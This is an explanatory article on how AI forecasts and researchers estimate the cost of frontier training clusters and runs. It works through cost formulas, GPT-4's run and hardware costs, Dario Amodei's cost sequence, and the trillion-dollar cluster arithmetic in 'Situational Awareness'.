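# How AI Scenarios Price Their Largest Training Clusters, from Ten Billion to a Trillion Dollars

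## What the price of a training cluster measures

A training cluster is a set of AI chips, with the servers that hold them and the network that joins them, on which a developer can train one large AI model. The training run, the computation that produces the model, occupies the cluster for some months, after which the owner can use the machines for other work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading system of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and that the hardware of the leading system of March 2025, the AI company xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion. Several well-known projections extend this growth to hundreds of billions of dollars, or a trillion, by about 2030.

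Those sums do not all cover the same thing. Some authors count only chips, servers and networking, while others add the building with its cooling and electrical equipment. A sum may also be the price of buying a whole cluster, the cost of owning it for a year, or the cost of using it for the few months of one training run.

### Computing speed

The unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The computing work in a training run is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second (FLOP/s). Chipmakers publish peak speeds, but chips run well below them in real training.

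Because AI chips differ in speed, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100e, since each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, also converts computing power into units of the H100.

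The conversion depends on the number format. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits mean less precision but more operations per second. An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and at about half that with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers uses the 8-bit speed, because Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues use the 16-bit speed for their forecast to 2030 and the highest speed across the three formats elsewhere in the paper, and they warn that the H100e "is not a standardized measurement". For most chips, the H100e count is about the same in any format, because peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. A cluster's speed in FLOP/s, however, is about twice as high at 8 bits as at 16.

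### Electrical power

Developers often describe their largest sites by electrical power rather than price. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A site's power figure depends on which equipment is counted. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Adding its share of the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, memory and internal links, brings the figure to 1,275 watts. Network switches and other computing equipment bring it to about 1,450 watts, which is called IT power. Site power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. Across the 96 sites in Epoch AI's data, site power is 20–50% higher than IT power.

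Company announcements do not always make clear whether they mean IT power or site power. OpenAI estimated that its total computing capacity was 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns a 90% probability that this figure is IT power. If it was site power, OpenAI's IT power was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and its stock of chips was proportionally smaller.

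### Hardware and facility

IT hardware means chips, servers and networking. Facility cost means land, building, cooling and electrical equipment. In March 2026 two buildings were running at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses. Epoch AI estimated their capital cost at $7.8 billion, of which $5.4 billion was IT hardware and $2.4 billion was facility construction. The buildings had 206 megawatts of IT power and 288 megawatts of site power, so their capital cost was $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $27 billion per gigawatt of site power.

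Epoch AI applies $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power to all the sites in its database, and says that this typically equals about $30 billion per gigawatt of site power. The $44 billion per gigawatt it quoted in November 2025 was for server power, which excludes switches and other equipment outside the servers. Dividing that figure by 1.14, Epoch AI's ratio of IT power to server power, gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Nearly all of the apparent fall in price from $44 billion to $38 billion therefore comes from the switch from server power to IT power.

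Estimates also differ in which costs they include. Pilz and colleagues count only hardware, and put the facility at roughly another $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI, in a separate model of what a data center costs per year, assumes the site buys its electricity from the grid. An owner who builds a power plant beside the site would probably pay more for the facility.

### Capital cost, yearly cost and run cost

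Capital cost is the amount a company must raise to buy and build the cluster outright before it can train anything.

The yearly cost of ownership spreads that sum over the life of the equipment and adds electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The spreading uses a capital recovery factor, the fraction of the purchase price that the owner must earn back each year to recover the money with a return:

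Capital recovery factor = i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

Here i is the yearly return that investors require (the discount rate) and n is the useful life in years. A machine that lasts five years and has to earn 10% a year has a factor of 0.26, compared with 0.20 if investors required no return. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer.

Run cost is the part of the cluster's cost that one charges to a single training run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, calculated it in two main ways. Their preferred method charges the run for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. For a run of some months this gives approximately:

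Run cost ≈ hardware value at the start × run time in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. They then added the cost of electricity. Their other method multiplies the number of chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Its results were about twice as high on average, and they expected it to overstate the cost for developers who own their chips or have private rental agreements.

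Both methods cover only the final, successful run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a whole project, including experiments and failed attempts, uses 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run. Researchers' pay is an additional cost.

### Three formulas

Most projections of cluster prices combine some version of three calculations. One of them turns a quantity of computation into a number of chips:

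Chips needed = FLOP target / (peak FLOP/s per chip × compute utilization × run time in seconds)

Compute utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how it calculates training compute, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for language models, though they were unsure of the best value, and Pilz and colleagues assume 40%. At the H100's 8-bit speed, finishing a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months takes about 128,000 H100s at 30% utilization, 96,000 at 40% and 77,000 at 50%.

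In writing about data centers, utilization can also mean the average share of a site's power capacity that it uses over time. Epoch AI assumes 71% when it calculates electricity bills. Power utilization is not part of the formula for chips, and a site can draw most of its power capacity while its chips achieve 40% of their peak speed.

The formula gives the cluster that a run needs, which may be much smaller than the largest existing cluster. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the computing speed that the largest known training runs required. Cost estimates based on the largest run can therefore differ greatly from those based on the largest cluster, even if they use the same prices.

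The capital cost follows from either the chips or the power:

Capital cost = H100e × price per H100e

Capital cost = gigawatts × cost per gigawatt

The price per H100e falls as chips improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-sales data puts the newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems at $33,000 to $42,000. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, which works out to $13,000 to $17,000 per H100e. The newer chip also draws more power, and the two cost nearly the same per watt of IT power, roughly $17 for the H100 and $16 to $20 for its successor. Epoch AI can therefore apply one cost per gigawatt to sites with different chips, while a price per H100e goes out of date with each generation.

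To reach a future date, authors multiply:

Future cost = today's cost × (growth multiplier)^(years elapsed)

Small differences in the annual cost multiplier lead to large differences in cost within a few years. In five years, a $6 billion cluster grows to $46 billion at 1.5 times a year, $192 billion at 2 times and $586 billion at 2.5 times. Cost also grows more slowly than computing speed, because each dollar buys more speed every year. If speed grows by a factor of 2.8 a year and price-performance (speed per dollar) improves by a factor of 1.4, cost doubles each year.

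### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

At round, illustrative prices, an H100 costs $25,000 as a bare chip and $35,000 with its share of a server. The network between servers adds a further 23%, the allowance that Cottier and colleagues use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 145 megawatts of IT power, at 1,450 watts per chip, and the facility costs $12 billion per gigawatt to build, using Epoch AI's figure.

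| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 100,000 × $25,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Chips in servers | 100,000 × $35,000 | $3.5 billion |
| All IT hardware | $3.5 billion × 1.23 | $4.3 billion |
| Facility | 0.145 GW × $12 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Capital cost | hardware + facility | $6.0 billion |
| Yearly cost | 0.24 × hardware + 0.13 × facility + electricity | about $1.35 billion |
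| Three-month run, by lost value | $4.3 billion × 0.25 × 0.32 | about $350 million |
| Three-month run, by rental | 219 million chip-hours × $2 | about $440 million |

This cluster costs $2.5 billion counting only the chips, or $6 billion counting everything. Pricing it by power, at $38 billion per gigawatt, gives $5.5 billion. This is half a billion lower than the $6 billion figure because $35,000 is roughly a public list price for a chip in its server, and the largest buyers pay less.

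The yearly cost leaves out maintenance, staff and taxes. It includes electricity at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which comes to less than $100 million. Most of the cost is hardware, so doubling the price of power would raise the total by only about 6%.

At 40% compute utilization, the three-month run performs about 6 × 10^26 FLOP and costs $350 million to $440 million, about 6% to 7% of the capital cost. The lower figure includes only the hardware's lost value, and electricity would add at most about $30 million. The higher figure is the rental cost, assuming $2 per chip-hour, the midpoint of the $1.50 to $2.50 that Epoch AI estimates for Anthropic, a large customer, in 2024. If the owner started the run a year after buying the chips, the lost-value method would give a cost of about $250 million for the same computation, because the chips would already have lost 28% of their value.

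### One cluster or one year of spending

"A trillion dollars" means two different things in this literature. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, it is the price of a single cluster. In *AI 2027*, it is a year of worldwide spending on AI. The investment bank Goldman Sachs also uses annual totals. Its baseline model implies $765 billion of capital spending on AI in 2026, rising later to $1.6 trillion a year. An annual total covers every company's new sites, including those that only run finished models for customers.

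## GPT-4: $40 million to train, $800 million to buy the hardware

A training cluster can cost far more than a training run. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost about $40 million. Later extrapolations of run cost build on their data, which cover 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models that had used the most computation when it came out.

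### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on the A100, Nvidia's predecessor to the H100, which sold for $15,000 in 2020. A server with eight A100s cost 1.66 times as much as the chips alone, and the network between servers added 23% to that. Each chip in a working cluster therefore cost about $30,600, so $800 million would have bought about 26,000 of them.

The next step is the loss of value as newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Cottier and colleagues applied this rate twice, first to the time before the run and then to the run itself:

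Start value = purchase cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since the chip became available)

Hardware cost of the run = start value × (1 − 10^(−0.14 × run time in years))

For short runs, they replaced the second formula with a simpler one that multiplies the start value by the run time in years and by 0.32. Over a full year, the simple formula gives a loss of 32% and the exact one gives 28%, but over three months the two nearly agree. The simple formula also requires only the total chip-hours, which outsiders can estimate more reliably than the number of chips or the length of the run.

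Cottier and colleagues counted a chip's age from 90 days after it went on sale, or August 2020 for the A100. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It has not published how long the run lasted, but assuming a three-month run reproduces the $40 million estimate.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware at purchase | 26,000 chips × $30,600 | $800 million |
| Value at the start of the run, after 1.75 years | $800 million × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) | $455 million |
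| Value lost in three months | $455 million × 0.25 × 0.322 | $37 million |
| Electricity | 26,000 chips × 0.66 kW × 2,190 hours × $0.08 | $3 million |
| Run cost | value lost + electricity | $40 million |

The chips had already lost 43% of their value on paper before the run began, and GPT-4's training cost includes none of that loss. They lost 8% of the remaining value during the run, which left about $420 million of value for OpenAI's later use of the cluster.

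The ratio of 20 to 1 holds only for a run of this length on chips of this age. If the same three-month run had started as soon as A100s were available, it would have used up $64 million of hardware value. A run in the summer of 2022 that lasted 33 days, the median length in the data, would have used up about $13 million. Cottier and colleagues found that purchase costs were 10 to 100 times run costs across all the models they studied.

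The depreciation rate has only a moderate effect on the cost, because a faster rate means that the chips lose more value during the run but are worth less when it starts. At 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, the hardware part of GPT-4's cost would be $31 million, and at 0.18 it would be $40 million. Writing off the purchase evenly over a five-year useful life would also charge $40 million to a three-month run.

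The assumption that value follows price-performance is more doubtful. A new A100 sold for $12,500 in 2022, while the formula valued a two-year-old one at about $7,900. A new chip is worth more than a used one, but demand for AI chips may well have kept used ones above the formula's value. Valuing the cluster at the 2022 price would raise the cost of GPT-4's training run to about $57 million.

### Rental prices and known bills

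For the rental method, Cottier and colleagues used prices for three-year commitments, because cloud companies had quoted them rates well below the public ones. The resulting estimates still averaged about twice those of the depreciation method. For GPT-4, AltIndex's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by more than 4,300% Since 2020*, a secondary source that draws on Epoch AI and Stanford University's AI Index, gives a range of $41 million to $78 million. The upper figure is probably the rental estimate. Spread over the 57 million chip-hours in the reconstruction above, it comes to $1.37 per chip-hour, compared with $0.70 under the depreciation method. Part of the difference covers the cloud company's building, staff and profit.

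Developers rarely publish both what they spent and what hardware they used, so Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two models. Meta's OPT-175B ran for 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, which cost $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the depreciation method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model from an open research collaboration, splitting the project's grant in proportion to energy use puts the final run at about $1.2 million, between the depreciation estimate of $0.8 million to $0.9 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. The depreciation estimate was too low both times, but two models much smaller than GPT-4 are weak evidence.

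For a single model trained on Nvidia-type chips (GPUs), the 90% interval for the cost of the training run is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The interval for the hardware's purchase cost is narrower, at 0.5 to 2 times the estimate, because that cost does not depend on the length of the run. GPT-4's hardware could have cost $400 million to $1.6 billion, a range that includes Aschenbrenner's figure of $500 million for the same cluster.

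### What the run cost includes

On average, AI chips made up 44% of the run cost of the models in the study, the rest of the server 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. The server share is based on only three comparisons between the price of a chip and the price of a server. The network share assumes that networking is always 19% of hardware cost. Neither the depreciation method nor these shares include the cost of the data center building.

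They also leave out the experiments and failed attempts before the final run, for which Cottier and colleagues allowed a factor of 1.2 to 4, based on a few earlier projects. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used at least 14% as much computation as the main run. Smaller models took about 63% of BLOOM's computation, and OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. At the range's median of 2.2, GPT-4's hardware cost over its whole development was about $90 million.

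Staff pay adds to the cost of hardware and energy. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the full development cost. Hardware made up 47% to 64% and energy 2% to 6%.

More recent company data suggest that the factor of 1.2 to 4 is too low as a guide to total research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research and development (R&D) computing with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models:

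| Company | R&D computing | Final runs' share | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about 10 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about 8 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about 4.4 |

Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies, disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from press reports of investor documents that included a projection for the last quarter of the year. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, one of which has a very uncertain cost.

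These multiples cover more than the earlier factor. Cottier and colleagues counted the work that led to one model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's R&D computing, including research that led to no release. They also measured dollars rather than FLOP, and experiments usually get less computation out of each chip-hour. Still, the evidence for the lower factor comes mostly from models of 2020 to 2022, and frontier companies probably spend a larger share on experiments now.

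### The trend to $1 billion

The cost of training runs in the study grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Costs estimated from rental prices grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (2.1 to 3.1). The cost of buying the hardware, based on 40 estimates, also grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (2.1 to 3.0).

These rates depend on which models are in the sample. Without the models that Google trained on its own chips (TPUs), whose cost outsiders have to estimate, run costs grew about 3 times a year. Purchase cost should grow more slowly than run cost when runs get longer, because a longer run costs more on the same machine. Training time was growing 1.2 times a year, which would imply that purchase cost grew only 2 times a year. Cottier and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to the different models in each calculation.

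To project forward, they started from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 and applied the growth rate up to the start of 2027, a period of 3.8 years:

$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

Growth of 2.0 times a year, the low end of the interval, gives about $560 million, and 2.9 times, the high end, gives $2.3 billion. The most expensive run reaches $1 billion in late 2026 at the central rate, in early 2026 at the high rate and in late 2027 at the low rate. Uncertainty about GPT-4's own cost affects the projection more than uncertainty about the growth rate. At the central rate, the projection for the start of 2027 is $330 million if GPT-4 cost $12 million and $4.5 billion if it cost $160 million.

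Cottier and colleagues did not extend the calculation to 2030, but at their growth rates, the costliest run would cost about $15 billion by the start of that year, and its hardware would cost about $400 billion to buy. The interval on the growth of purchase cost gives a range of about $125 billion to $1.4 trillion for the hardware. If the purchase trend from GPT-4 continues unchanged, a cluster would therefore cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, with no further assumption about AI.

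The assumed growth rate has a large effect over longer periods. In an earlier extrapolation, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* started from $380 million for the most expensive run in 2025 and assumed that the cost would grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6 times. At that rate the cost would pass $233 billion around 2040, compared with 2032 if it grew 2.4 times a year.

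### Amodei's billion, ten billion and hundred billion

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described faster growth. His best-known sequence goes from $1 billion to $10 billion to $100 billion, and he gave versions of it in several interviews. The earliest was with the venture capital firm a16z, apparently in 2023. In April 2024 he spoke to the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* quotes him from that interview. In June 2024 he appeared on In Good Company, the podcast of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, in the episode *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*. The fourth interview, from November 2024, is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

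| Interview | Current models | Next models | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z, about 2023 | $100 million | $1 billion in 2024 | several billion, perhaps $10 billion, in 2025 |
| The Decoder, April 2024 | $100 million | close to $1 billion, already in training | $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 |
| In Good Company, June 2024 | $100 million | about $1 billion, already in training | $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025 to 2027 |
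| Lex Fridman Podcast, November 2024 | about $1 billion | a few billion in 2025 | perhaps above $10 billion in 2026, then $100 billion clusters by 2027 |

The $1 billion and $10 billion figures are costs of training runs. In April 2024 Amodei was describing what models cost "to train", and Cottier and colleagues also took his $1 billion as a run cost. He did not say whether he was counting rental, hardware depreciation or something broader. He put the cost of early-2024 models at $100 million, accurate to within a factor of two or three. That range fits both the $40 million and the $78 million estimates for GPT-4.

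The $100 billion figure is harder to classify as a training cost or a purchase price. In June 2024 Amodei said that the amount of funding for models might go to "10 or a hundred billion". Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* reported this as the cost of training a model. When the interviewer asked about 2025, Amodei confirmed only that training of models on the order of $10 billion could start that year. In November he said that companies had ambitions to build "hundred billion dollar clusters" by 2027, which is a purchase price.

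The sequence is also more consistent if the last figure is the price of a cluster. If a company bought $100 billion of new hardware and used all of it for a three-month run, the hardware would lose about 8% of its value, or $8 billion. A $10 billion run in 2026 would therefore need a cluster of roughly the same size as the $100 billion one in 2027. A $100 billion run of the same length would need about $1.2 trillion of hardware.

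Amodei has since used a trillion-dollar figure for a different quantity, a company's yearly purchase of computing for all purposes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he said Anthropic could not commit to buying $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027, because it would go bankrupt if its revenue fell even somewhat short.

### What the largest runs cost in 2025 and 2026

Public estimates of the cost of the largest recent runs are in the hundreds of millions of dollars. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $390 million. The low values give $130 million and the high values $1.2 billion.

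Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and $490 million to train. The number of chip-hours is uncertain because xAI says little about its training runs. The rental and depreciation methods gave the same median, whereas they had differed by a factor of two in the earlier study. One reason is that the H100s were newer than GPT-4's A100s. At the list prices used for the 100,000-chip example, a new H100 in a cluster loses about $1.60 of value an hour, not far below its rental price of about $2. xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, whose hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, about 14 times the cost of the run.

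The 2.4-times trend predicts about $310 million for July 2025, so Grok 4 was well above it. *The price of the frontier*, a chart by Dror Poleg from Epoch AI's database with data to July 2026, shows the record run at roughly ten times GPT-4's cost in 2023 dollars, or about $400 million, while the trend would give about $740 million by that date. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the chart includes only models whose cost Epoch AI could estimate, and companies disclose little about their newest ones.

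Amodei put the cost of training the models of late 2024 at $1 billion, to within a factor of three. The estimated costs of GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 both fall near the bottom of that range. His figure for 2025 and 2026, $5 billion to $10 billion, is at least ten times any published estimate for a single run and closer to the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on all its R&D computing in 2024.

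## The trillion-dollar cluster in "Situational Awareness"

The trillion-dollar figure for a single training cluster comes from a table in *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay in June 2024. He started from the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and assumed that the world's largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years until about 2030.

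| Year | Size relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100e | Cost | Power | His comparison for the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| about 2024 | 10 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| about 2026 | 100 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| about 2028 | 1,000 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium-sized US state |
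| about 2030 | 10,000 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

Every column depends on the number of H100e. Outside estimates, including one from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put GPT-4's cluster at about 25,000 A100s. Aschenbrenner assumed an H100 was two to three times as fast as an A100, which gives 8,000 to 12,500 H100e, and rounded to 10,000. He dated this cluster to August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, and assumed the number of H100e would grow by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. For the power column, he assumed 1 kilowatt per H100e. A cluster that drew 100 GW all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of the 4,250 that US power plants generate a year.

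Aschenbrenner applied the factor of 3.2, which describes the yearly growth of training runs, to clusters. The two can grow at different rates, because a run can also grow by lasting longer. His rate has since fitted clusters better than runs. It equals 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 7.2 months, and Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of frontier training runs at 5 times a year since 2020.

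Only the first and last rows have a definite cost. If the cost grew by the same factor every year between them, that factor would be 2.6, and the cost would reach about $3 billion in 2024, $22 billion in 2026 and $150 billion in 2028. Cottier and colleagues found nearly the same factor, 2.5, for hardware purchases, but their trend leads to only about $400 billion. Most of the difference arises because their trend runs for 6.8 years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2030, while Aschenbrenner's runs for eight. At 2.5 times a year, the extra 1.2 years triple the cost.

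### Two routes to $500 million

Aschenbrenner estimated the cost of GPT-4's cluster from rental prices and from purchase prices:

Rental: 25,000 A100s × $1 per hour × 2 to 3 years = $440 million to $660 million

Purchase: 10,000 H100e × $25,000 ÷ 0.5 = $500 million

The rental route depends on how long the chips stay in use. Four years at $1 an hour would have given about $880 million. The purchase route depends on the assumption that chips account for 0.5 of the cluster's cost. He took this figure from an analysis of the total cost of owning a large H100 cluster, in which the chips made up about 40% of the cost and Nvidia's networking equipment another 13%. Excluding the return that investors require, the chips' share rises to about half.

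Both methods include more than capital costs. The non-chip half of Aschenbrenner's estimate covers power and maintenance staff along with the building, cooling and networking, and a rental price also covers the cloud company's running costs and profit. The effect is small because hardware makes up most of a cluster's cost. In the 100,000-H100 example, the chips alone are 42% of the capital cost, so doubling their price would give $5 billion, compared with $6 billion from the full calculation.

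The choice of chip makes a larger difference, because the purchase route converts the computing speed of GPT-4's A100s into H100s, which buyers received in quantity only from 2023. Applying the same doubling to 25,000 A100s at their 2020 price of $15,000 each gives $750 million, close to the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated. Aschenbrenner's $500 million is therefore nearer to the cost of replacing GPT-4's cluster in 2023 or 2024 than to what its owner paid. This affects how many years of falling prices to count when extending the figure to 2030.

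### Why he priced the whole cluster

In 2024 people often gave the cost of GPT-4 as $100 million, which Aschenbrenner took to be the cost of renting the chips for the length of the run. He considered it a mistake to measure the cost this way. He argued that a company that wants one of the largest clusters in the world cannot simply rent it for three months, and that it also needs the machines to test ideas at a smaller scale, allow for failed runs and train other models.

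According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs, which supports his point about experiments. His point about renting needs a qualification, because developers do rent very large sites. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic signed an agreement in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of that site, which SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns. Renting spared Anthropic the initial outlay only because the owner had already spent an estimated $12.9 billion on the site.

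At Aschenbrenner's rate of $1 per GPU-hour, three months on 25,000 A100s cost $55 million, about a ninth of the cluster's price. At the same ratio, a three-month run on the trillion-dollar cluster would cost about $110 billion.

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster of about $100 billion or less would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of skilled people. The trillion-dollar cluster might then be used to train and run systems far beyond human ability. If AGI proved harder to build than he expected, it might need the trillion-dollar cluster.

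### From $5 trillion to $1 trillion

A cluster 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion at constant prices. That is $50,000 for each of 100 million H100e, with the building and the other equipment included. Aschenbrenner reached $1 trillion by assuming that FLOP per dollar would improve by about 35% a year:

Cost in 2030 = $5 trillion / 1.35^(years of improvement)

Aschenbrenner did not say how many years of improvement he counted. A fivefold cost reduction at this rate would take 5.4 years. His table covers eight years, which would bring the cost down to about $450 billion, less than half his figure.

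The shorter period is easier to defend. The table starts in 2022, but its first cost assumes $25,000 per H100, the price at around the time Aschenbrenner wrote. That price already reflects earlier improvements, so the count should begin in 2023 or 2024 and last about six years, which gives about $830 billion. A cost of $1 trillion corresponds to 5.4 years of improvement, which from June 2024 would end in late 2029. Aschenbrenner may have counted this way, but he writes that a 35% rate "would give us" the trillion, which suggests that he may also have chosen the rate to fit the result.

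His rate of 35% a year was higher than the historical rates he cited. He noted that the best AI chips had improved by less than a factor of 10 in FLOP per dollar over the previous decade, which is at most 26% a year. At 35% a year, they would have improved by a factor of 20. He estimated that the two-year step from the A100 to the H100 brought perhaps a factor of 1.5, or 22% a year, including the gain from 8-bit numbers. He estimated a similar gain for the B100, the H100's planned successor, but thought that Nvidia had priced it unusually low to keep competitors out.

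He also expected progress to slow because designers had already specialized their chips for AI, and memory and the links between chips were improving more slowly than the processors. He thought shortages might push prices up, but that Nvidia might have to accept lower profit margins. After six years of improvement at the historical rate of 26%, the cluster would cost about $1.3 trillion.

The price of computing speed has since fallen faster than Aschenbrenner assumed. Epoch AI divided the total computing speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers spent on them. Adjusted for inflation, speed per dollar rose by 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Without the adjustment, the rate was 45%. Until mid-2024 the gain was only about 6% a year, so he was writing at the end of a slow period. After that, speed per dollar roughly doubled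 each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

The cost of 100 million H100e, starting from $50,000 each, depends heavily on both the rate and the number of years:

| Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar | 5.4 years | 6 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $5 trillion | $5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| 26%, tenfold in a decade | $1.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $790 billion |
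| 35%, Aschenbrenner's rate | $1.0 trillion | $830 billion | $450 billion |
| 49%, Epoch AI's measurement | $580 billion | $460 billion | $210 billion |

The 49% row probably understates the cost of a cluster. Epoch AI's measurement covers chips alone, at their peak speeds, and counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay to have them made. The rest of a cluster may not get cheaper at the same pace.

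The cost of a whole site gives a rougher test of the essay's price path. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, from August 2026, lists SpaceXAI's newer site at 1.11 million H100e and an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100e. If computing speed per dollar had risen 35% a year from mid-2024, when a cluster cost $50,000 per H100e, the cost would have been about $27,000 by mid-2026. The site's estimated cost per H100e is about a fifth higher than that.

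Aschenbrenner expected the cost of power to rise because companies could no longer just draw on existing power plants and would have to pay for new ones in advance. He put gas-fired plants at under $1,000 per kilowatt, which comes to about $100 billion for 100 GW, a tenth of the cluster's price. He thought the more efficient kind of gas plant would take about two years to build, but by 2026 the wait for large gas turbines had reached six years, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions.

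Aschenbrenner called all these "very rough numbers" and thought a trillion dollars might well buy 4.5 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4's cluster had, rather than the four in his table. That would be 316 million H100e at about $3,200 each. Reaching that price over six years would require FLOP per dollar to improve by about 58% a year, which is faster than Epoch AI's central estimate but within its interval.

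### One kilowatt per H100e

For power, Aschenbrenner assumed no improvement at all. He used 1 kilowatt per H100e in every row of the table, while the price per H100e fell to a fifth of its starting level. The cost per gigawatt therefore falls just as far, from $50 billion to $10 billion:

| Year | Cost, if it grows evenly | Cost per H100e | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $500 million | $50,000 | $50 billion |
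| 2024 | $3.3 billion | $33,000 | $33 billion |
| 2026 | $22 billion | $22,000 | $22 billion |
| 2028 | $150 billion | $15,000 | $15 billion |
| 2030 | $1 trillion | $10,000 | $10 billion |

The starting figure of $50 billion per gigawatt is partly due to rounding. "Situational Awareness" uses 1 kilowatt per H100 for simplicity, though its notes cite an estimate of 1,400 watts with cooling, networking and storage. At 1,400 watts, $50,000 per H100e would be $36 billion per gigawatt, not far from the $30 billion per gigawatt of site power that Epoch AI gives for recent sites.

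The 2030 figure of $10 billion per gigawatt is much harder to accept. At the Stargate site in Abilene, construction alone cost $8.3 billion per gigawatt of site power. At that rate, the 2030 budget would leave less than $2 billion per gigawatt for hardware, compared with about $19 billion at Abilene.

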